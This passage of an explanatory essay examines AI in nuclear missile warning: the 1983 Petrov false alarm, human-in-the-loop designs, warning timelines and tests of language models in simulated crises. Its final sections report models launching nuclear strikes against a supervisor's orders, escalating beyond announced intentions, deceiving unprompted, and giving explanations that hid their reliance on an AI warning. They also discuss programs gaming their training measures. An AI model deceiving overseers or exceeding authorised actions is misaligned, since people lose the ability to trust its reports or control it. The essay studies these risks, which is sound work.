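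Leaders rarely see sensor data. Brzezinski apparently heard about 2,200 missiles over the telephone, and any president would depend on a similar briefing. In 1979 and 1980, lower-ranking officers protected leaders by comparing the alarms with separate evidence. If a program replaced those officers, the president's briefing might sound the same, but no person would have examined the alarm before it reached the White House.

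There are good reasons to limit the promise to the launch decision rather than extend it to every use of AI. Nearly everyone accepts such a limited promise, and it still allows engineers to build filters that might have prevented the 1983 alarm altogether. A ban on all AI in warning would sacrifice those benefits and would be very hard to verify, since inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret software. Governments could still require someone with access to separate sensor reports to assess each serious alarm.

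### Three people in the loop

Strictly speaking, a human in the loop is a person whose decision is required before a specified step can happen. The definition doesn't cover what information that person has, and not all governments use the term in the same way. We can see the term's weakness by imagining three different people in Petrov's position.

**A person who sees the raw data** would in practice see reports from each sensor before a program merged them into one conclusion, because nobody could read the millions of brightness values that a satellite sends down. In November 1979, seeing the separate sensor reports was enough to expose the simulated attack.

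In 1983 the satellite's own data would have supported the alarm. But the officer could have seen that there were only five apparent missiles, all from one area, and later that the radars still showed none. Access to the data gives people a basis for doubting an alarm, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Suppose an officer sees only a confidence score, such as a 90 per cent chance of attack. Without other information, he can only choose a score above which he accepts an alarm. Engineers could have built the same cut-off into the software, so his approval adds no new check.

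The officer can add something if he knows a fact that the program wasn't given, such as that Khrushchev is in New York. But to use it properly, he has to know what the score already takes into account. In the more accurate of the two invented systems described earlier, about 90 per cent of all alarms are real, but only about 28 per cent of those that show five missiles. Suppose the officer sees a score of 90 per cent, and a colleague then tells him that the alarm shows only five missiles. If the score didn't take the number of missiles into account, the correct figure is about 28 per cent. If it did, and other evidence was very strong, 90 per cent may be right.

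He could also make the opposite mistake. If the screen shows 28 per cent because the program has already accounted for the number of missiles, and he reduces the odds by a factor of 25 again, he will get about 1.5 per cent. He might then dismiss a real attack while believing he had reasoned carefully. A display listing each sensor's contribution would reduce this problem. Hays recommends that such systems show their reasoning in steps people can follow, though he admits this becomes harder as AI grows more capable.

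When **a person can only veto**, the alarm goes forward unless someone stops it. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. An officer that uncertain could withhold approval if the system required it, and the alarm would wait. With only a veto, he might do nothing, and the alarm would be reported as real. The same would happen if a telephone line broke or he panicked for a moment.

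Requiring approval also has a drawback, because a hesitant officer would hold up a real warning as well as a false one. A military that fears a surprise attack therefore has a reason to prefer the veto. Specialists often call the veto arrangement "human on the loop", but Su and colleagues note that states have not agreed on a definition of either phrase.

| Arrangement | Does it fit the Biden–Xi wording? | Must a person approve the warning? | Could the person have doubted the 1983 alarm? | And the November 1979 alarm? |
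|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees separate sensor reports and must approve | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the number and location of the launches | Yes, because the sensors had detected nothing |
| Sees only a score and must approve | Yes | Yes | Only by using outside knowledge | Only by using outside knowledge |
| Can only veto | Yes | No | Depends on what the person sees, and doubt must be strong enough to act on | The same |

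All three arrangements fit the Biden–Xi wording as long as a leader makes the final decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly says it is unclear what would count as meaningful human control if decision-makers relied on AI-generated assessments. Hays warns that human oversight on paper often fails under time pressure, complexity and automation bias, and argues that designers should build displays and procedures around human judgement from the start.

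Petrov might not have been "in the loop" by a strict definition. The launch data probably went up the chain of command without his approval, so his role was closer to that of an officer with a veto. But he could see the number of missiles, knew the software and could telephone people who were willing to listen. An officer who had to approve every alarm but saw only a score would have more formal control than Petrov did, but fewer grounds for rejecting an alarm.

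## Whether faster warning leaves more time to doubt

The sixth step of the argument about AI is that software will speed up missile warning and leave people less time to doubt. Defenders of AI agree that warning will be faster but think people will have more time to doubt. Software doesn't change when a missile arrives, so if it saves five minutes of analysis, people should have five more minutes to check the result. Which side is right depends on who gets those minutes and what the rules let them do in that time.

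### The case that speed helps

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that automation can give leaders more time by shortening the steps needed to launch. A leader who knows that the missiles will respond within seconds can wait longer before giving the order. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds, which Horowitz and colleagues think helped make leaders comfortable with the change.

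Fewer steps can mean fewer safeguards. Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets if someone launches them without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

Horowitz applies the idea to warning in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He suggests that recognising a launch faster could "buy back time" for the leader. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgements and slow, deliberate ones, and expects extra minutes to allow more deliberation. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, similarly writes that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. Su and colleagues accept that this is possible.

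Earlier detection of a land-based missile can add very little time to doubt a warning. Satellites already detect the exhaust about a minute into the flight, so even a perfect sensor would gain only about a minute. The rest of the time saved has to come from faster analysis.

### A budget for thirty minutes

According to QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, an ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. After detection, confirmation and a briefing, the president might have at most two or three minutes to decide.

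No country has published a full timetable, so the one below combines American and Soviet figures. The seven minutes for assessment come from November 1979, when American officers took six to eight minutes to conclude that an apparent attack was simulated. The radar times are for the Soviet network, which could detect missiles only in the last ten to fifteen minutes of flight. Two figures are assumptions: three minutes to brief the leader, and five minutes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos before the incoming warheads land.

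| Event | Minute, if assessment takes seven minutes | Minute, if AI takes seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 0 |
| Satellites detect the missile | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment ends | 8 | 1 |
| Briefing ends | 11 | 4 |
| Leader could give the order | 14 | 7 |
| Radar could first confirm or contradict the satellites | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| Last moment for launch on warning | 25 | 25 |
| Warheads land | 30 | 30 |

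AI gives the leader seven more minutes before the deadline, but all seven come before the radar has anything to show. The time available with both kinds of evidence is:

time with both = last moment for launch − whichever comes later, radar's first view or the end of the briefing

The briefing ends at minute 11 with the slow assessment and at minute 4 with the fast one. Radar's first view comes at minute 15 to 20, so in either case the leader has five to ten minutes with both the briefing and the radar data. If the briefing starts only after radar has confirmed the attack, it takes up three of those minutes and leaves two to seven, which is close to the two or three in the QOSHE article.

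The radar times don't move because they depend on the curve of the Earth. Ignoring the slight bending of radar beams in the atmosphere, a radar on the ground can detect an object at height H from a distance of up to

distance = R × arccos(R / (R + H))

with R the Earth's radius and the angle in radians. An ICBM 1,200 km up, near the top of a typical flight, comes into view from about 3,600 km away. Montana is roughly 8,000 km from Moscow, so a radar near Moscow would detect nothing for more than half of the journey, however good its software.

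A radar closer to the launch site would detect the missile sooner. AI might also help with over-the-horizon radars, which performed poorly in Soviet service. If machine learning could make them reliable, officers might have independent evidence within the first few minutes. That gain in accuracy could help them question a warning more than any time saved on analysis.

With the slow assessment, a leader who acts as soon as possible gives the order one to six minutes before radar could contradict the satellites. A few extra phone calls could delay the order until the radar evidence arrived, even if nobody chose to wait. With the fast assessment, the order could come eight to thirteen minutes before that evidence. An organisation that speeds up its analysis therefore loses some of the protection that slowness gave it, and has to replace it by deliberately waiting.

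### Whose minutes AI would save

Officers use the seven minutes of assessment to check the alarm. During this stage, Petrov compared the alarm with what he knew about the software, and officers in 1979 noticed that the satellites had detected nothing. If a program does this work instead, the time goes to a leader who knows much less about the alarm than the officers, who are best able to question it.

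An AI program and the duty officers could also work in parallel. The program would alert the leader's staff at minute 1, and the officers would keep checking until minute 8 and report what they found. Nobody would have less time to doubt the warning, and the leader would get an early notice marked as unchecked. But commanders might be tempted to shorten the officers' check, because the officers would usually agree with the program. Messmer warns that operators may have too little time or information to challenge a wrong decision by AI.

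Horowitz and colleagues borrow the term "tight coupling" from research on industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, one action triggers the next with little slack for a person to notice a problem and step in. Automation can tighten the coupling even when a person formally approves each step. A warning that automatically opens the leader's conference call leaves less slack than one an officer has to phone through.

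They also suggest using some of the saved time to let the officer interpret the sensor's signal himself. Oko's screen displayed "launch", which was the computer's interpretation. If it had reported only what the sensor measured, a flash, the officer would have been less likely to trust it automatically, but he would have needed extra time to work out what the flash meant.

### A missile from a submarine

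A submarine can fire from much closer. For a 12-minute flight, an invented but plausible figure, the only other assumption that needs to change is the radar time. A missile 200 km up is visible from about 1,600 km away, so a coastal radar facing the right way might detect it by about minute 4.

| Event | Minute, if assessment takes seven minutes | Minute, if AI takes seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 1 | 1 |
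| Radar could first confirm or contradict the satellites | 4 | 4 |
| Assessment ends | 8 | 1 |
| Briefing ends | 11 | 4 |
| Last moment for launch on warning | 7 | 7 |
| Leader could give the order | 14 | 7 |
| Warhead lands | 12 | 12 |

In a submarine attack, the slow part is the assessment rather than the radar. If the assessment takes seven minutes, it ends too late for launch on warning. Even if it takes two or three minutes, about as long as officers needed to recognise the false alarm of June 1980, the briefing would end at minute 6 or 7 and leave almost no time to decide. With AI, the leader would have three minutes to consider both kinds of evidence. On these figures, the case for faster warning is much stronger for submarine attacks than for land-based missiles.

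But because the process was slow, a false alarm about a submarine-launched missile could hardly have led to launch on warning. The predicted time of impact would have passed before anyone could give the order. In October 1979, the Pentagon's duty officer held back partly because that time was passing. Faster software gives the leader three minutes to doubt the alarm, but it also makes a mistaken launch possible in that time.

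If AI let a state launch on warning of a submarine attack for the first time, its leaders could still choose not to. The state would be no worse off if it kept its old policy and used AI only to get leaders to safety sooner. The danger is that it would adopt a launch-on-warning policy because the software had made one possible.

### How organisations spend the time they save

Armed forces have so far used AI mostly outside nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The best evidence of what organisations do with the time AI saves therefore comes from conventional war.

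Agahi reports that AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. She cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Messmer mentions Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying targets, whose operators reportedly lacked time to verify its recommendations. Neither example suggests that faster analysis automatically gave people more time to check.

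Another case from that war is closer to missile warning, because it began with a false report of a threat. According to a CNN investigation relayed in Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, an American analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when an official looked more closely and found the error.

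CNN's sources said pressure to produce intelligence faster let such mistakes through. The work is classified, so outsiders can't easily check their account, but as told it fits the case against speed. The chatbot saved time at the start, but nobody used that time to check the result until an operation was under way, and the person who stopped the operation had time to look.

A targeting staff can use a saved hour to find more targets, but a missile warning centre has one alarm to assess and a fixed deadline, so it gains nothing from reaching a verdict early unless someone wants to act early. Horowitz also notes that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that "militaries want their systems to work". These are good reasons to expect more restraint in nuclear warning than in targeting.

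Some people want the state to act early or automatically. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated strategic response system based on AI to keep its deterrent credible. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026 Risk 4* (2025) describes a broader drift in that direction, warning that AI's speed is leaving human judgement a marginal role in conflict and that authority may pass to machines without anyone intending it. That description fits much of the change in targeting better than it fits what is publicly known about missile warning.

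### Rivals and their missiles

A state has more reason to launch its missiles early if a rival seems able to find and destroy them faster. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may lead a state to put more AI into its nuclear forces or to adopt launch on warning. Horowitz adds that the speed of conventional war could have the same effect, if leaders fear losing so quickly that they would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

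China is a possible example. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack. The researchers wrote in 2019 that China was investing heavily in AI decision-support systems, partly so that its forces could recognise and respond to a disarming strike sooner. A state that fears missing an attack has less reason to use the time it saves to question a warning.

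New weapons shorten the time too. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department organisation, claims that people now have less time to verify an alert and consult than at any point since the Cold War, citing Russian hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. A claim this broad is hard to test, but hypersonic gliders do leave ground radars less time to give warning, because they fly much lower than ballistic missiles. According to the radar formula, a glider at a height of 50 km comes into a ground radar's view only about 800 km away. At 5 km a second, it would reach the radar in less than three minutes.

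Because launching takes five minutes, radar would confirm a glider attack too late. A state facing gliders could either launch on satellite evidence alone or give up launching on warning. Faster software would not give it another option, though satellites that tracked the glider by a different method might.

### More information than a leader can weigh

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, Slovic and Lin argue that current AI could help trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. None of this requires the AI to malfunction. Even accurate reports could overwhelm a leader if they arrived faster than anyone could weigh them.

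A leader can take in little in the time available. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute can get through about 450 words, roughly a page, in a three-minute briefing. If AI finds ten times as many relevant facts, the briefing still has room for the same 450 words, so a person or a program has to leave the rest out.

Extra reports can also make an alarm look better supported than it is. A hurried leader may hear ten assessments that agree without realising that all of them are based on the same satellite picture.

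False material makes the problem worse because someone has to spend time ruling it out. The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk of nuclear escalation* (2026) warns that AI-generated videos, invented witnesses and manipulated satellite data can overload analysts as well as mislead them. Even a fake that convinced no one could use up two of the seven minutes that faster analysis had saved.

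AI can also reduce overload, and Agahi expects it to help analysts who can't keep up with the growing flow of satellite and radar data. Agahi's claim and Slovic and Lin's warning can both be right because they concern different people. A duty officer has more sensor readings than anyone could examine, so software that sorts them leaves more attention for the doubtful ones. A leader has only a few minutes to listen, and faster sorting doesn't add any. The warning therefore applies most strongly to leaders, and to systems that send them more reports instead of better-chosen ones.

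### What the launch policy allows

For the land-based missile, the effect of faster analysis depends on what has to happen before leaders may order a launch.

| Required before a launch | Earliest order, with a seven-minute assessment | Earliest order, with AI | What could expose a false alarm like that of 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite warning | Minute 14 | Minute 7 | Only doubt about the satellite report |
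| Radar confirmation | Minute 15–20 | Minute 15–20 | Empty radar screens |
| Nuclear explosions | Minute 30 | Minute 30 | No explosions |

Faster software changes only the first row, where it can help a leader who chooses to wait and harm one who feels bound to act at once. In the other two rows, the rule makes everyone wait, so the sunlight over Montana could not have led to a launch even if a program had quickly classified it as an attack.

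The effect of faster warning also depends on Soviet launch policy, which is disputed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* assumes that Soviet doctrine probably required immediate retaliation for any incoming attack. A faster Oko would have been more dangerous under that doctrine, but it would have made little difference if Podvig is right that the General Staff would normally have waited for explosions. The sixth step of the argument therefore holds only for some launch policies.

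A state gives up very little by requiring radar confirmation of an attack by land-based missiles, because it can still launch before they land. Against submarine-launched missiles, the requirement leaves three minutes in the example, and only if the assessment is fast. Against low-flying gliders, it may rule out launch on warning. Waiting for explosions works against every kind of missile, but the state must accept losing many of its silos and perhaps its capital.

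Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that expect enough of their forces to survive an attack have less reason to take risks with automation, because failing to detect one would be less disastrous for them. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to take those risks. The countries least able to wait could then be the first to adopt the fastest systems.

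Automation can also give leaders more time without speeding up the warning. The Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, was meant to do this by making it easier to wait. In the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collect, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour after detecting an explosion and losing contact with the General Staff, then pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officers described its purpose as taking pressure off their leaders, who could then choose not to act on a doubtful warning. Accounts differ on whether Perimeter entered service, and a false reading from its sensors could have been catastrophic.

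The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For missile warning, one firebreak could be a lock that blocks a launch order until radar confirms the attack. Its value would depend on who could override it, since Soviet leaders could bypass their own radar requirement.

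## Whether a machine could do the doubting

A lock that blocks a launch order until radar confirms the attack makes everyone wait, but it doesn't judge whether the alarm is true. Some defenders of AI think software could make that judgment too. If they are right, the seventh step of the argument fails, because software could do the doubting in people's place.

There is a strong case that a program could weigh the evidence better than Petrov did. He put the odds of an attack at 50-50, which was far too high given any plausible base rate, and he had to reason in his head while a siren sounded. A program can combine the base rate, the number of missiles and the position of the sun in one calculation, and its performance doesn't decline over a 12-hour shift.

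Petrov's doubt involved four tasks. He noticed that the attack pattern was implausible, suspected a fault in the system, looked for independent evidence, and had to report a judgement he was unsure of. Software is much better suited to some of these tasks than to others.

### Noticing an implausible attack

A machine could do a simple version of this doubting without AI. Oko already graded alarms by size, so engineers could have added a rule that marked any alarm of fewer than 20 missiles from one area as doubtful. That rule would have flagged the 1983 alarm, but not the massive simulated attack of November 1979. An enemy who learned of the rule could also have evaded it by opening with 20 missiles from two areas.

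Machine learning adds little here, because it has no real attacks to learn from.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read news and intelligence reports as well as sensor summaries, so it could in principle use outside facts such as Khrushchev's visit to New York. It would have to identify the relevant facts without being swayed by the rest.

### Suspecting a faulty sensor

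Software can help most with recognizing reflected sunlight. Engineers know the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields precisely, so a program can calculate every minute whether sunlight could be reflecting off high clouds into the telescope. Oko was changed to filter out such reflections only after the false alarm had exposed the problem.

A program can also test whether a bright spot behaves like a rocket. A missile accelerates along a predictable path and its engines burn out after a few minutes, while a reflection shifts with the sun and the clouds. The program can estimate a likelihood ratio by measuring how well each explanation fits the same readings.

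Faults that nobody has met before are harder. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure how far a new reading lies from the examples used in training. For a single measurement, the distance might be:

distance = |new value − average value| / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the training values typically fall from their average. Suppose the angle between the sun and the telescope's line of sight averaged 60 degrees in the recordings, with a standard deviation of 15. If the sun then lined up exactly with the missile fields, the angle would be zero, four standard deviations below the average, and the program would flag the reading as unfamiliar.

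But if engineers had given the program only the brightness of each patch of ground, it might have flagged nothing. The 1983 reflections matched the expected pattern of a launch so well that the computer gave them its highest rating. Modern methods compare thousands of features at once, but they too can detect anomalies only in what they measure.

### Waiting for other evidence

A computer can wait without strain and calculate what radar should show by a given time. An empty radar screen is not evidence against an attack until missiles would be in view. If the radar would then detect 95 per cent of them, an empty screen has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 20. A program can make this adjustment at the right minute, whereas an officer might be reassured by the empty screen too early.

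The program's designers still have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If five missiles should be in view and none appears, cutting the odds by a factor of 20 for each missing missile would reduce them more than three-million-fold. But one broken radar could miss all five, so the true reduction might be little more than 20-fold.

In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" proposal, under which anomalous inputs would automatically slow a nuclear command system, and compare it to what Petrov did by instinct. The delay would have helped in 1983, but a real attack would also produce anomalous inputs, and an enemy who could disturb a satellite might trigger the delay on purpose. Software can carry out the delay, but leaders have to decide whether they can accept the risk of waiting.

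### Reporting uncertainty

Petrov was unsure but reported that the alarm was false. A program could instead report a probability, which is useful if it is calibrated. Of the readings that a calibrated program rates 70 per cent likely to be missiles, about 70 per cent turn out to be missiles. Engineers can check a program's calibration on recordings they did not use to build it. If only half of the readings rated at 70 per cent were missiles, they can adjust the program to report 50 per cent for such readings.

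A method called conformal prediction also lets a program decline to choose. Imagine an archive of 999 rocket launches and 999 reflections that engineers have kept out of the training data. The program scores how strange each recording is for its own kind. When a new reading arrives, the program compares it with the launches:

p = (number of archived launches at least as strange + 1) / (999 + 1)

If p is 0.01 or less, meaning that no more than nine of the archived launches were as strange, the program rules out a launch. It then makes the same comparison with the reflections. There are four possible results:

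| Could it be a launch? | Could it be a reflection? | What the program reports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Launch |
| No | Yes | Reflection |
| Yes | Yes | Cannot tell which |
| No | No | Unlike either |

The last two are different forms of doubt. "Cannot tell which" calls for another sensor, while "unlike either" suggests a fault or something new. A single confidence score could hide that difference.

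The mathematics guarantees that the program will wrongly rule out a new launch no more than 1 per cent of the time, however good or bad its scoring is. This holds only if the new launch is like a random draw from the same source as the archived ones. Peacetime tests from known sites may meet that condition for the next peacetime test, but an enemy would choose the conditions of a real attack, so the guarantee may not apply to one.

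### Attacks nobody has recorded

Engineers can therefore calibrate a program's answer to "Is this a rocket?" much better than its answer to "Is this an attack?" Even the first answer depends on how common rockets are. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of missile and non-missile readings. If such a program rates a reading 90 per cent likely to be a missile, then a missile is nine times as likely as other sources to produce that reading (a likelihood ratio of 9). If only one in 1,000 readings on duty comes from a missile, the correct figure is about 0.9 per cent.

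The correction is easy when engineers can count how often rockets fly. But someone has to guess how likely an attack is, and the program's precise-looking answer will depend on that guess.

Testing has a similar limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system raises no more than one false alarm per million hours, engineers would need to run it for about 342 years without one. They can save time by replaying old recordings from many satellites. But each year of recordings contains only one autumn equinox, so even a huge archive may include few examples of the alignment that probably fooled Oko.

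A program can also be most confident about the readings it knows least about. Consider a very simple classifier that judges brightness alone:

confidence that it is a missile = 1 / (1 + e^−(brightness − 10))

Suppose all the program's training examples had a brightness between 5 and 15, in invented units. At 10 its confidence is 50 per cent, and at 15 it is 99.3 per cent. A reflection with a brightness of 30, twice that of the brightest training example, gets a confidence of 99.9999998 per cent. The program has extended a pattern from its examples to a level of brightness where it has no examples. An engineer might conclude that no missile is that bright, much as Petrov grew suspicious of the perfect rating.

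Large neural networks are more complicated but can make the same kind of mistake. One remedy is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, which helps when they respond differently to unusual inputs. But if every network has learned that brighter signals are more likely to be missiles, they will all confidently mistake a bright reflection for one.

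Another remedy is a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, though the first real attack would be unfamiliar too. If the detector flagged nearly all attacks and nearly all novel faults, a flag would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would hardly help distinguish between them. It would be a good reason to look more closely, but not enough to decide whether the warning was real.

### Deception and shared mistakes

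Sunlight set off the 1983 alarm by accident, but an enemy might look for weaknesses in a program deliberately. If a program makes a certain mistake one night in a thousand, an opponent who can recreate the conditions may be able to cause it on a night they choose. A third party could try to start a war by faking an attack. An attacker could instead disguise real missiles as a fault, so that software built to doubt false alarms would dismiss a true one.

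People can be deceived too, but nobody can practise on an exact copy of a duty officer. Someone who stole the warning software could privately test millions of inputs and keep the ones that fooled it. It would be difficult to reproduce those inputs as something a telescope would see from 30,000 km away. Altering the data on its way to the command post might be easier, though a direct line from another sensor would help expose the change, as it helped expose the false alarm in 1979.

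Using several AI systems sounds like an obvious protection. Suppose three programs each endorse one false alarm in ten, and all three agree on nine out of ten real attacks. The value of their agreement depends on whether the same false alarms fool them:

| How the programs err | False alarms that all three endorse | Likelihood ratio when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 900 |
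| A fifth of each program's errors fool all three | about 2% | about 44 |
| The same false alarms always fool all three | 10% | 9 |

Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit, and overlap is likely because the programs may use data from the same satellite, learn from the same archive or build on the same company's model. If one program receives another's conclusion before reaching its own, it may repeat that conclusion. An officer who saw three green lights could not tell from the display whether the programs had reached their results independently. A plain radar that works on different physics could be more useful than two additional programs, even if it were less accurate than either.

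### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could question a warning on broader grounds than a launch filter can, because they can discuss intelligence, politics and sensor reports together. Early results were poor. The undergraduate thesis that tested people's trust in AI also presented its five crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now long out of date.

When an AI with a perfect record falsely warned of an attack, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Neither model launched in the same crisis without the AI's warning. Like the people in the experiment, both models gave the AI's advice more weight than the warning indicators justified.

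There were only ten runs per condition, so the percentages are rough. A model with a 25 per cent chance of launching in each run would still have about a 6 per cent chance of no launches in ten runs. The explanations are at least as worrying as the launches. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 didn't cite the AI's warning as a reason and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. An officer who relied on that explanation would have believed the model had checked the evidence itself.

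*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

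The most widely reported figure from the study is 95 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear threats. The paper gives 95 per cent both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for those in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only one case was a deliberate choice. In the other two, a random accident in the game made GPT-5.2's already extreme move more severe.

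Those accidents are the closest the games came to a false alarm. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with a more aggressive one. The rival saw the action but didn't learn that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and Payne found that models could not distinguish them from deliberate moves. This is weak evidence about the models' capacity for doubt, because the rival had no second source to consult, and Petrov would also have struggled to tell an accident from an attack if he had known only that a missile had landed.

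The models' written reasoning is more relevant to the fourth task, reporting uncertainty. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", yet it moved to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. In another, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias assessments towards the worst case. Six turns later, on the final turn before the deadline, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. A warning system whose stated doubts had so little effect on its recommendations would be hard to use safely, even if the doubts were sensible.

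In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give stable answers. They gave eight models expert-written scenarios and asked every question five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

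The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, so some disagreement was to be expected. Engineers could reduce the variation, but that would not necessarily make a model better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers. The benchmark had no correct answers, and its options did not include asking for more information, which a doubtful officer would often want to do.

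Wording, as well as chance, can affect what a model chooses. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use significantly more often, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. A threat to survival can justify a different response, but it would be weak evidence that a satellite had detected a missile.

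The language of a prompt can change a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing a rival that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five models recommended a launch in most or all runs whatever the language. The instructions told the models to win and made a launch the surest way to do so, which may explain much of this.

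GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a national leader | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play a national leader | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on striking a defenceless rival | Every run |

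The same model can look cautious in one game and reckless in another. Its behaviour under a deadline is a concern because missile warning always has one, although the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. But none of these games tested how well a model can assess sensor data. The researchers told the models what the situation was and asked them to choose what to do, whereas Petrov had to judge whether the warning on his screen was true. A model's caution or aggression in a crisis game therefore doesn't show how well it could tell a missile from sunlight.

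A proper test would use sensor recordings of real launches and real false alarms, and would keep some kinds of false alarm out of the training data. Engineers could, for example, withhold every recording made when the sun lined up with the missile fields, then see whether the program identified the false alarms in those recordings. They would have to count the real launches it dismissed as well as the false alarms it caught. They would also have to compare its results with those of officers working alone and officers using the program.

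### Why a system can't be its own check

A program learns to do well on whatever measure its developers use in training. Suppose they score it by how few of its alarms are false. No attack happens during training, so a program that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score.

Developers would notice such a crude failure and add recordings of missile tests. The program might then learn to recognise tests, which come from familiar sites, and miss launches from anywhere else. It would still do very well on the same score, whether it ran the check itself or a second program did. To find the error, developers would need a different measure, such as how the program handles launches from sites that were not in its training data.

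A system with aims of its own would be a harder problem. A general-purpose model that can plan might come out of training pursuing something other than accurate warning, which could give it a reason to make an alarm look more or less credible than it was. Nothing suggests that a filter for satellite data could develop such aims.

There is some evidence that models can deceive in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises tests of 12 models by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which models deceived without being instructed to and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In Payne's crisis games, Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The games allowed bluffing, so this is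 evidence of an ability to mislead but doesn't establish a hidden aim.

Asking a system like this whether it is working properly would provide almost no evidence, because a sound system and a deceptive one would both answer yes (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A second copy would not be an independent check, since it would have the same training and quite possibly the same reason to mislead.

Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with arms control. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. They measured the neutrons the warheads gave off, a physical test that trained experts on either side could check. AI has no comparable test that can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce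 evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Missile warning has one advantage here, because a ground radar can check the program's most important finding, that missiles are on their way, and the radar echo doesn't depend on the program's training. But the radar is a check only if its readings reach an officer without passing through the program first.
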